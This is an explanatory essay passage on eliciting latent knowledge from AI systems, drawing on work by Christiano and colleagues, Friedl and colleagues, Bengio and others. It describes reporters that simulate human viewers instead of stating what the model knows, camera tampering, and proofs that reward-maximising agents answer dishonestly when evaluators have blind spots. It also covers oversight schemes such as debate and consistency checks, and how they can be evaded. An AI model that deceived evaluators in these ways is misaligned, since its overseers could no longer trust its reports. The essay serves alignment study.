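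Researchers can try to avoid the wait by backtesting, which means giving a model only the information available at some past date and asking it about what has happened since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many ways for later information to leak in. One example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the model has information that its answer is being scored in 2025, it can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The problem gets worse over longer periods. A valid backtest of a thirty-year forecast would need a model trained on nothing from the last thirty years, which would be very different from the model the company wants to use.

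Many long-range questions also depend on the same few events, so many correct answers may be only weak evidence of skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner for the next American presidential election and bases every prediction about politics in 2025 on that choice. If the election is a toss-up, the forecaster has a 50% chance of appearing highly skilled across all those questions because of one lucky guess.

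Scores on near-term forecasts can do little to settle disagreements about the long term. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts, about long-term threats to humanity. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 several times higher than the superforecasters did. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups scored about equally well on these questions, and both had underestimated progress in AI, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

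### Checking forecasts against one another

The company can find some errors in long-range forecasts without waiting, by asking its AI several related questions. If the AI gives a 12% chance that the transformers will need emergency replacement by 2036 and a 9% chance that they will need it by 2046, at least one figure is wrong, because anything that happens by 2036 has also happened by 2046.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for tasks where people cannot judge whether an answer is correct. They found a chess program that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and forecasts by GPT-4 in which sports records got worse over time. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out a longer list for forecasting. With F(P) as the probability that a forecaster gives to P, the list includes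 these rules:

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) |

Passing every check is only weak evidence that an AI's forecasts are accurate, although a violation does prove that something is wrong. An AI that is wrongly certain the transformers will last can satisfy every rule by giving 0% to failure by 2036, 0% to failure by 2046 and 100% to no failure at all. Any set of forecasts that describes a single possible future will pass, however inaccurate it is.

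Correcting an inconsistency does not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, either. If an AI gives 30% to failure and 60% to no failure, it can satisfy the negation rule by raising the first figure to 40% or the second to 70%, and the rule does not favour either change. The checks are most useful for rejecting a forecaster or finding questions on which its reasoning is unstable.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to use a subtler inconsistency to detect a human simulator, a reporter that answers as a person who saw the same video would. For example, an action might make the diamond much more likely to look safe because it helps the vault's AI tamper with the camera, though people do not know this. A human simulator can explain the safe-looking video by either tampering or a successful defence, so it gives each a probability of about 25%. But it gives only 0.5% to both happening together,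 compared with about 6% if they were independent. People would find it odd for a good defence to make tampering so much less likely, so training could penalise this pattern. But Christiano and colleagues also describe how a reporter could avoid the penalty by starting from the human simulator's answers and adjusting them until the odd pattern disappears, which would make the answers more consistent but not honest.

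### Asking only about the next day

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to guide an AI's long-range plans without asking anyone today to judge the distant future. People would ask the AI only narrow questions that use concepts they already have and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening.

The most important narrow questions are about why people appear safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept them safe, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded it. But the cameras might be pointing at moving pictures, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their brain cells. The AI only has to avoid endorsing the ordinary explanation when it is false, and does not have to explain how any of these tricks works. For example, if someone swaps a chair for an identical one at 7:05,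 the AI should not say that the chair looks the same at 7:06 because nothing happened to it.

The vault's owner could use such questions to judge the next 24 hours, and leave everything later to people who will know more. The procedure, in a simplified form, is this:

1. The AI considers its possible actions and predicts the people who might exist tomorrow as a result, such as the owner if it locks the door tonight and the owner if it does not.
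2. She asks narrow questions about what happened to each of them. If one went hungry and the other ate, she will probably prefer the one who ate.
3. She chooses the person she would most trust to make the next choice. This will usually be a future version of herself, but it can be someone else.
4. The AI predicts whom that person would choose in turn, and so on through a long chain.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

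Nobody in the chain has to evaluate more than a short step, and the people further along may understand questions that the owner cannot yet grasp. The AI still has to make long-range predictions, and nobody can check them by their outcomes beforehand. Christiano and colleagues think these predictions can be rough. In their view, the AI does not need to know what people will eventually want. It needs to keep them safe, gain influence on their behalf and leave its use to them. The proposal depends on several assumptions:

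- The AI answers the narrow questions honestly, which is a large problem in itself.
- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly attend to basic needs while humans work out what they want.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what their successors would say.
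- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.
- The AI can answer questions such as what the owner would say next week if it did one thing today and another tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether this is a reasonable thing to ask of it.

The assumption about waiting is hard to meet because some large decisions can't be postponed. A government that puts off deciding whether to dam a valley is in effect choosing not to dam it for now.

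Small errors can also accumulate along the chain. If each daily choice had a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one such error in thirty years would be about 67%. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk as essentially inevitable, because people shape their future selves through daily choices with or without AI. People can also correct many errors later, if they still see them as errors.

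### When the consequence changes the judge

A plan can change the people who will eventually judge it. If power cuts increase slowly under the AI's management, from one hour a year to ten over three decades, customers in 2056 who have never known better service may be as satisfied as their parents were. Even a survey taken after the full thirty years and answered honestly could then give the plan a good rating that is wrong by the standards of the people who approved it.

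The company can guard against this by writing down today's standard and counting the hours. That works when people know what they want to measure and expect to keep wanting it. But people expect to improve some of their values, so they cannot hold their successors to every opinion they have now.

Christiano and colleagues raise this difficulty against their own proposal, using the example of a ten-second advertisement. A brilliant marketer carefully chooses the advertisement to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. Five years after watching it, a man concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He sees nothing wrong with his thinking over those five years, either beforehand or afterwards. If the AI judges outcomes by his final opinion, it has no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

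Narrow questions can reveal that a person on camera is an actor, but they will not expose the marketer, because they cannot distinguish chance from a clever plan that works for reasons the person asking does not understand. To the man, the choice of advertisement looks random.

The proposed remedy relies on this kind of manipulation being rare unless somebody aims for it. Before watching, the man has no strong preference among the many advertisements he might see, so the futures that follow look equally good to him. In almost all of them, he later thinks that filling the world with paperclips would be bad. The AI should therefore judge the result by averaging over all these futures, instead of using only the one the marketer selected.

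With a thousand possible advertisements, for example, the man might rate a world of paperclips at −10 after watching any of 999 of them, and at +100 after watching the marketer's. His rating in the future that actually happens is +100, but his average rating across all thousand is about −9.9. The AI can detect from this gap that something is wrong, even without information about how the advertisement works or whether anyone intended to manipulate him.

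An AI might also find it easier to manipulate people into being pleased than to serve them well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people from one possible future judge another, so that an AI could not improve a future's score by changing the people in it. But the judges may not want the same things as the people whose future they are judging.

They call averaging their current best guess and say that finding out whether it is viable will take much more work. One reason is that the AI has to consider what the marketer might have done differently, as well as its own options. It is unclear whether people can get reliable answers to such questions, and the AI may not be able to follow the marketer's reasoning closely enough to know what the alternatives were.

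The verdict people reach in most possible futures can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can think well only in air of roughly the normal composition, and that in most other mixtures they slowly go mad without anyone noticing. An AI that averaged people's opinions over many possible atmospheres would then adopt the opinions of the mad. The same method could discard a good argument along with a manipulative advertisement if most futures did not contain them.

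They suggest starting from the average and letting good reasons override it, such as evidence that one set of conditions is closest to those in which humans evolved. They would not give special weight to what would have happened if the AI had left things alone, because a marketer may already have chosen the advertisements in that future.

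## The argument for reading a model's knowledge, premise by premise

When nobody can check a plan by its outcome before acting on it, the AI that found the plan may still have worked out whether it is safe. This is the main reason for wanting a readout. For the electricity company, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company must decide whether to carry out the AI's plan for its grid.
2. No observation the company can make beforehand will distinguish a safe plan from a harmful one.
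3. The model holds information that does distinguish them.
4. The model's answers may differ from the information it holds.
5. The company therefore needs a route to that information whose reliability it can establish without checking the answer itself.

People can often trust an ordinary instrument without acting on its reading to see whether it was right. An electrician doesn't have to touch a dangerous cable to check a voltmeter's reading, because she understands how the meter works.

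For many plans, the company can make a useful observation beforehand, such as a trial in one district, and does not need the argument. Where no such observation exists, the conclusion still does not quite follow, because even if the company cannot count on the model's answers, it needs the model's information only if it has no other good way to decide. It can always drop the plan, losing whatever the plan would have saved, and several proposals aim to do better than that. The first claim to examine is that the model holds this information, since otherwise there is nothing to read.

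### What a forecast of the footage requires

To forecast the footage after tampering, the SmartVault's predictor must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues make this argument for an imagined predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing how they depend on each other. If it predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere among the probabilities it has calculated. They accept that a real model would be messier and might rely partly on simple correlations.

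A predictor can sometimes forecast accurately from correlations alone. If 999 of every 1,000 recordings in the training data end with the diamond in view, it can forecast a diamond every time and be right 99.9% of the time without representing thieves. The argument is much stronger when the forecast changes with the details of the plan. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts an unbroken view of the diamond if the vault slides a picture in front of the lens at noon, and a glimpse of an empty pedestal if the vault does this two seconds later. It is hard to see how the predictor could get both right without keeping track of the picture and the diamond.

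The argument is weaker for the company's transformers. Training pushes a predictor to represent tampering because tampering changes the readings it has to forecast. If running a transformer hot ages its insulation but changes no reading for ten years, a predictor trained on one-month forecasts gains no accuracy by representing the ageing. So we have better reason to think a model represents sensor tampering than to think it represents side effects that no sensor records.

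The company could narrow this gap by training the predictor on more kinds of data, such as decades of oil tests from old transformers. A predictor that represented ageing would forecast those tests better and might then apply what it learned to a new plan.

### What capable agents must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar claim about agents that have no separate predictor. They showed that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. Researchers use "world model" loosely (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but in this theorem it means an estimate of the probability that each action will take the environment from one state to another.

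The proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose an agent will press a sticky switch 100 times, and someone offers it a choice between two goals, that the switch works at most k times or that it works more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so if it changes from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the switch probably works about 30% of the time.

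Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a row that the agent can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n at 101 and δ at 10%, the error for a transition that happens half the time is at most about 0.075. For one that happens once in a thousand times, it is at most about 0.005. This bound is nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent this competent could still treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn some rare transitions, but safety checks are often meant to catch rare failures.

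The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, whereas the company's problem is about facts it cannot observe. Cifuentes (2026) removed this assumption in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. In his version, the agent may observe very little, but its goals are still about the actual state of the environment, and it must be good at achieving them. He notes that if the goals are about observations instead, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent, so no choice it makes can be wrong.

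The SmartVault's search looks for good footage, so it has a goal of this second kind, though Cifuentes does not discuss cameras. His theorem would apply to an agent that was good at actually keeping diamonds safe. But the owner can't know whether an agent is good at this, because she has no way to tell when a diamond is safe.

Richens and colleagues add that their result does not show whether an agent uses its world model, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

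### Whether there is a belief to read

A model might contain the information in a form too scattered for any readout to find. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a language model counts as a belief.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
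| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about facts the model should know | It marks half of a list of well-known facts as false |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | It accepts "the cable is hotter than the switch" but rejects "the switch is cooler than the cable" |
| Uniformity | The same signal marks truth in every subject | It marks truth for statements about cities but not for statements about transformers |
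| Use | The model relies on the signal to produce its output | Researchers reverse the signal and the answers stay the same |

Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where what is true and what most experts accept are nearly always the same. Testing for coherence does not separate the two either, because what a group accepts can be perfectly consistent. Uniformity matters most to the company, because it would use the signal on a subject where it cannot check the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In one set of experiments, the signal for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

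They think language models might have nothing that meets all four criteria. But they reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot have beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so was useful.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the idea from the outside, by checking whether a single number could predict what a model would do. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case they collected three probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

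Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the chance of the event was above one in three, told that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it did not. Someone with a settled belief about that chance who cared only about the average result would make the same choice in all three versions.

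Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, they also remained accurate on wordings and subject areas not used to fit the method. Asking a model once for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together.

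The inferred beliefs depended partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. A readout of "what the model believes" may therefore depend on when someone takes it.

The study makes it more plausible that capable models have something stable enough to be worth reading, at least for single yes-or-no questions. It also suggests that in ordinary circumstances, the probability a capable model states is close to the one it acts on. But it tests whether a model's responses are consistent with each other, not whether they reveal everything the model has worked out. A human simulator that based all its answers and decisions on what a person would conclude from the footage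 would do very well on this test. Smolin and Wilder leave open what beliefs are, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have any.

### Plans that people can follow

The company could avoid relying on the model's knowledge by accepting only plans its engineers understand. The AI would propose and explain one action at a time. An engineer would approve the action only if she saw why it was sensible, and training would reward the AI for approved actions instead of good-looking results. The AI would not be rewarded for putting a picture in front of a camera, because no engineer would see a good reason for it.

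This rules out every plan that works for reasons people cannot follow, and these may be the most valuable plans a powerful AI can offer. Christiano and colleagues worry that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results could be very effective. If so, someone would have a strong incentive to do it and might do it despite the risk. A company can protect its own grid by refusing such plans, but it cannot protect a neighbouring company's grid.

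The engineer still assumes that each action does only what she thinks it does, and that actions that are safe separately are safe together. If she misses a problem in one action in a thousand, she has about an 18% chance of missing at least one in a plan of 200 actions. The chance may be higher if the AI still chooses its proposals by their predicted results, because the search may then tend to select harmful actions that look sensible to her.

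### Debates before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge plans they could not assess alone. One AI defends the plan and another attacks it, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

The judge does not need to follow the whole argument if the debaters can narrow their disagreement. Suppose the case for the plan is a calculation of 1,000 steps. The defender states the result at the halfway point, and the critic picks the half that contains the error. They do the same with that half, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

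The company would have to run two capable AIs and pay for the judge's time, and the more persuasive AI might win when it is wrong. The company would also have to trust the judge to settle whatever question the debate comes down to. That trust is reasonable if the question is a step of arithmetic. But if the question is whether the plan will overheat a particular transformer, and no instrument can settle it, the judge can only guess which AI to believe.

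Debate also relies on the critic to find the flaw. Two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things, so they may never argue about the harm that matters.

### Proofs about a described world

The company could instead require a proof. Engineers would write a mathematical description of the grid and a precise definition of harm, and the AI would have to prove that the described grid never reaches a harmful state under the plan. A computer can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The proof would also cover every situation the description allows, which no number of trials could do.

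Most of the effort goes into writing the description. Richens and colleagues note that several safety proposals need an accurate predictive model of this kind. They see a major obstacle in that agents may become capable in complex environments faster than people learn to model those environments.

The company would be trusting that the description matches the real grid and that the definition of harm leaves nothing important out. If the description assumes that transformers never age, the AI can give a flawless proof that a plan is safe even if the plan would wear them out.

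Richens and colleagues suggest getting around this obstacle by extracting the description from the capable agent itself. But the company would then be relying on a readout again, because the proof would be only as good as the extracted description. The extraction would also be least reliable for rare failures, where a safety proof needs it most. With the figures above, an estimate of zero could mean that a failure never happens or that it happens once in a thousand times.

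### An AI that predicts but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a system that tries to understand the world but has no goals in it. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would answer questions with probabilities, averaging over those theories.

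The system would favour short theories that fit the data well. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. Bengio and colleagues expect theories with hidden aims to start out less probable, because describing the aims takes extra bits. They would also train the system on fixed data, so that it could not improve its score by changing the world, and start it afresh for every question. The company could ask it for the probability that a plan will cause harm, and reject the plan if that probability exceeded some limit.

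Much of what people write is false, so a model trained on text may learn to repeat what people would say. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads the project, wants the training data to present a statement as true only if people are sure of it, as they are of a proven theorem. The data would present any other statement only as something that someone wrote, and the system would have to explain why they wrote it. They might have written it because it is true, or because they wanted to mislead. People could later ask the system whether something is true, instead of what somebody would write about it.

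In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio accepts that such a system might know something and not report it. He claims that people could still trust its confident answers. The system would answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and with enough data and computing power, its only mistake would be to answer "unknown" when it could have said more. If the company acted only on a confident answer that the risk was low, it would reject some good plans but would not approve a bad one because of a confident falsehood.

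Future harm is uncertain, so the system could rarely determine whether "this plan will cause a blackout" is true or false. Bengio would instead ask whether the probability of a blackout lies within a certain range, such as 90% to 95%. The claim that it does is true or false given the data, and the system could in principle work out which.

His guarantee holds only in the limit, and a real system will have finite computing power. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The system can miss a good theory, and nothing guarantees that it will detect the gap. Suppose all the theories it has found put the chance of harm at 0.2%, and it has missed one that deserves a weight of 10% and puts the chance at 40%. The system should then report about 4.2%, but it reports 0.2%, and a company that accepts risks of up to 1% approves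 the plan. Bengio and colleagues would give the system every existing human theory to consider, which would help with known dangers but less with new ones.

Another difficulty is that people can mark a statement as true only when they are sure of it. The system might therefore learn from these statements to be a human simulator, and confidently report that the diamond was safe whenever the tampering was good enough to fool a careful person. Bengio's argument that the mistakes would all be harmless concerns statements that can be deduced from other statements. It is less clear that the argument covers judgements based on sensors.

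When an audience member asked which part of the project might be hardest, Bengio raised a related problem, that statements whose truth nobody can observe might come to mean something different from what people mean by them. He thinks this should not happen but cannot completely rule it out, and he suggests testing whether the system uses such statements as an ordinary language model would.

If Scientist AI worked, the company would still be acting on a model's report about facts it could not observe. The proposal is therefore better seen as a way to make such reports trustworthy than as a way to do without them. It drops ELK's requirement that a model report everything it knows, but the model's confident answers must still be true.

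### When the model does not know

Suppose the company had a perfect readout, which showed a harm if and only if the model represented it. If the model had no information about transformer ageing, the readout would correctly show that the model represented no such harm, and the company could easily mistake this for evidence that the transformers would not be harmed.

How much a reading of "no harm" is worth depends on how likely the model is to represent a harm that is real. If the company starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance of harm, Bayes' rule gives these results:

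| Chance that the model represents a real harm | Chance of harm after a reading of "none" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 10% |

If a company assumed the top row but the bottom row was correct, it would think it had cut the risk to about one in a hundred when the risk was still one in ten. Improving the readout would not help, because the readout is already perfect. Letting the model answer "unknown" would help if the model represented its own uncertainty about ageing, but a model that doesn't represent ageing may not represent that uncertainty either.

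A faithful readout is therefore never enough by itself to show that a plan is safe, because the company also needs evidence that the model has learned about the kind of harm the plan might cause. The company needs a readout only for plans it cannot judge another way and is unwilling to give up. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly consider measuring beliefs an important tool, but neither sufficient by itself nor always necessary. For example, people may be able to trust a system without measuring its beliefs because it estimates its own uncertainty reliably.

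A readout is better suited to rejecting plans than to approving them. Even if the model represented only one real harm in ten, the perfect readout would never raise a false alarm, so the company could reject any plan for which it showed harm.

The company could try to find out which row of the table it is in by adding known faults to a simulated grid and counting how many the model represents. If the model represented 90 of 100 planted faults, the company could have some confidence that it represents other faults of the same kinds. But the engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and the company wants the readout partly to find harms they haven't thought of.

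## Why right answers to checkable questions do not vouch for the rest

The obvious way to get a trustworthy readout is to train the model on questions whose answers people can check, then rely on its answers to the ones they can't. Christiano and colleagues start from this proposal. They give the SmartVault's predictor an extra part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions. For training data, they have a weak AI operate the vault. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching can tell. People label what happened in each case, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers.

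A reporter trained to answer checkable questions correctly could still be a human simulator, which ignores the predictor's conclusions and answers as a viewer of the footage would. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats it as plausible at first sight that the reporter would also be honest about tampering that nobody can see. The predictor must already account for such tampering to forecast the footage, so the most natural way to answer may be to put its conclusions into words, as a direct translator does.

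Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks in categories such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which category it falls into. The human simulator works out from the footage and the vault's actions where a viewer would think the diamond was. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

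| What happens | What the footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond behind a picture that slips | A picture sliding off the lens | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond behind a picture that stays in place | A diamond | No | Yes |

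People can label the first three cases correctly, and the two reporters never disagree on them. Suppose the owner initially gives each reporter a 40% chance of being what training produced, and gives a reporter that answers at random the other 20%. A long run of right answers rules out the random reporter and raises the other two to 50% each. Ten thousand more right answers would leave both figures at 50%, because either reporter would have given them.

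Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. If a case like the one in the last row gets into the training data, people will label it "yes". The human simulator will give the same answer, and training will penalise the direct translator for its correct one.

### Three attempts at better labels

Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy through a game in which one side proposes a method for training the reporter and the other describes a situation where that method would fail. Their first three proposals all try to get correct labels for cases that would fool an ordinary viewer, since those are the cases where the two reporters' answers differ.

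"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first proposes asking the person who operated the vault what happened. A trusted operator tries to fool other people and then labels the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitated this viewer would lose points, because the operator would label that answer wrong.

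A more diligent simulator would check for all 100 flaws, as an ideally thorough person might, and would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would go wrong only if the vault's AI used something no person had thought of, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

People could learn about transistors, so the next proposal gives them AI assistants to help them do research. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, the research may take too much work. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, may find useful patterns with far less work than people need to find explanations they understand. For example, training a model to predict how a protein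 folds may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why it folds that way.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* aims for a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the predictor alone. Even after learning what they can within that limit, people may understand less than the predictor does. A reporter that answered questions by simulating these people would pass every test they could set, but would miss tampering that relied on what they had not learned.

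In the third proposal, a computer searches directly, without doing the research, for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people adopt it. This might give them everything the predictor has learned, but the best picture for predicting video might not include diamonds or robbers, a problem called an ontology mismatch. Someone who predicted the video perfectly by tracking atoms might be unable to say whether the diamond was still in the room.

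Matching an AI's internal model to human concepts may not be hopeless. Christiano and colleagues compare it to being handed the code of a simulation of our universe. Once people found which parts of the code corresponded to everyday objects, the match might be obvious. But the researchers cannot yet describe how people would recognise the right match in every case, and a search guided by labelled examples might again find the human simulator, which predicts what a person would answer instead of reporting what the AI knows.

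A proposal loses this game if it fails in a single plausible situation, so the counterexamples do not show that it would usually fail. An engineer might still sensibly use operators' labels, because they expose more bad reporters than viewers' labels do. But if a method stopped working soon after AI systems surpassed people, as Christiano and colleagues fear, a human simulator would keep answering the checkable questions correctly, so those answers would not reveal the failure.

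### Truthful answers and honest ones

The argument so far depends on stories about vaults. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn it into mathematics, starting with a distinction between two kinds of good answer. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the agent thinks most likely. Let x be everything the agent observes and Pr_A the probabilities according to its own model of the world. An answer y is honest if

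Pr_A(y | x) ≥ Pr_A(y′ | x) for every other possible answer y′.

One example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats what they say, he is always honest, even though he is occasionally wrong. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules them when they are right. He is honest too, but his model of the world is bad.

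Honesty in this sense is a modest standard. If a model thinks there is a 40% chance that a plan will cause a blackout, its honest answer to "Will there be a blackout?" is "no". Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models mostly assert facts instead of listing probabilities. They note that other readings of the question would need other definitions.

There is a proof that, for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This is a reason to train honesty by rewarding true answers, but in practice the reward comes from an evaluator, who may be wrong.

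Suppose developers train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, and reward it for agreeing with an engineer. Some of the code has a rare timing fault, which the engineer misses 60% of the time. A capable agent can recognise the fault. If it answers "incorrect", it gets the reward 40% of the time, and if it answers "correct", 60%. Any such agent that maximises its reward will therefore answer "correct" while believing the code is incorrect.

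This is an instance of Theorem 5.1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest, because it simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer missed the fault only 40% of the time, honesty would still earn the most reward. Random mistakes therefore do little harm, unlike a consistent blind spot, which makes dishonesty the best policy.

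Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. In Friedl and colleagues' version of the code example, every label the engineer gives during training is right, so an agent that reports whether code is correct earns exactly the same rewards as one that predicts the engineer's verdict (the simulator). Later, someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see. The first agent reports that the code is incorrect, while the simulator answers "correct", as the engineer would. Under the theorem, training may produce the simulator if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training and the training strategy does not favor one agent over another when both do equally well in training.

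Even when an agent's goal is known, its choices in familiar cases may not show what it will choose in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how they work in its training population, where the first succeeds for two patients in five and the second for three in five. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit the training data perfectly. In one, the first treatment succeeds for one in five of these new patients and the second for four in five, so the AI should choose the second. In the other, the first succeeds for four in five and the second for two in five, so it should choose the first. Nobody can tell from the AI's earlier choices which model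 it has learned.

Past behaviour is still some guide to what an AI will do. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out a decision in advance, and this is generally easier when the new conditions were common in training. Tampering that deceives everyone is unlikely to have been common there, at least among the cases that people labelled correctly.

### What the theorem leaves open

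Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how often it would. The result also depends heavily on the paper's definition of "indifferent", under which a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given that definition, the conclusion follows almost immediately once someone has shown that both agents do equally well in training. Real training may well favour one of them, since gradient descent finds some solutions much more readily than others. In practice, developers therefore need a reason to think training favours the honest agent, and perfect training scores are not such a reason.

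One way Christiano and colleagues tried to make training favour the direct translator was to penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to map a few human concepts to the predictor's representations. This would help if the predictor represented the world much as people do. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, finding the diamond among them may take a more complex model than imitating a person watching a video.

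They could instead penalise the time it takes to answer. The simulator has to reason through the whole situation as a person would, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage may last as predictors grow, and they are more hopeful about this penalty than about their other ideas. The penalty would work only if the training questions were hard enough to slow the simulator down. They cannot rule out that someone will find such questions.

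A related idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish forecasting the footage, but this can favour the simulator over the translator. The penalty is meant to favour the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the stone only if nobody can find out. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether there is a theft, so the simulator can answer first.

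Friedl and colleagues leave to future work the option of basing feedback on what goes on inside the model as well as on its answers. Their theorems assume that the humans and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This excludes ontology mismatch, so the risk they prove exists even in an easier version of the problem. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its own reward. They say their results apply equally to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI, so removing a system's goals would not by itself settle which kind of answer it had learned to give.

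### Whether honesty generalises anyway

Models trained on checkable questions may usually turn out honest, even if honesty isn't guaranteed. For a model that already has a concept of truth, "say what is true" could be a simpler rule to learn than "say what this engineer would conclude", and neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors, whereas a perfect imitator would have copied them all. The paper adds that systematic errors are more likely to survive, because copying a simple, repeated mistake earns a lot of reward.

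*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on model-generated labels instead of human ones. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and code. This is good evidence that a model's own judgement can replace a lot of human labelling, but weaker evidence about hidden tampering, because the scores cover only tasks where someone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

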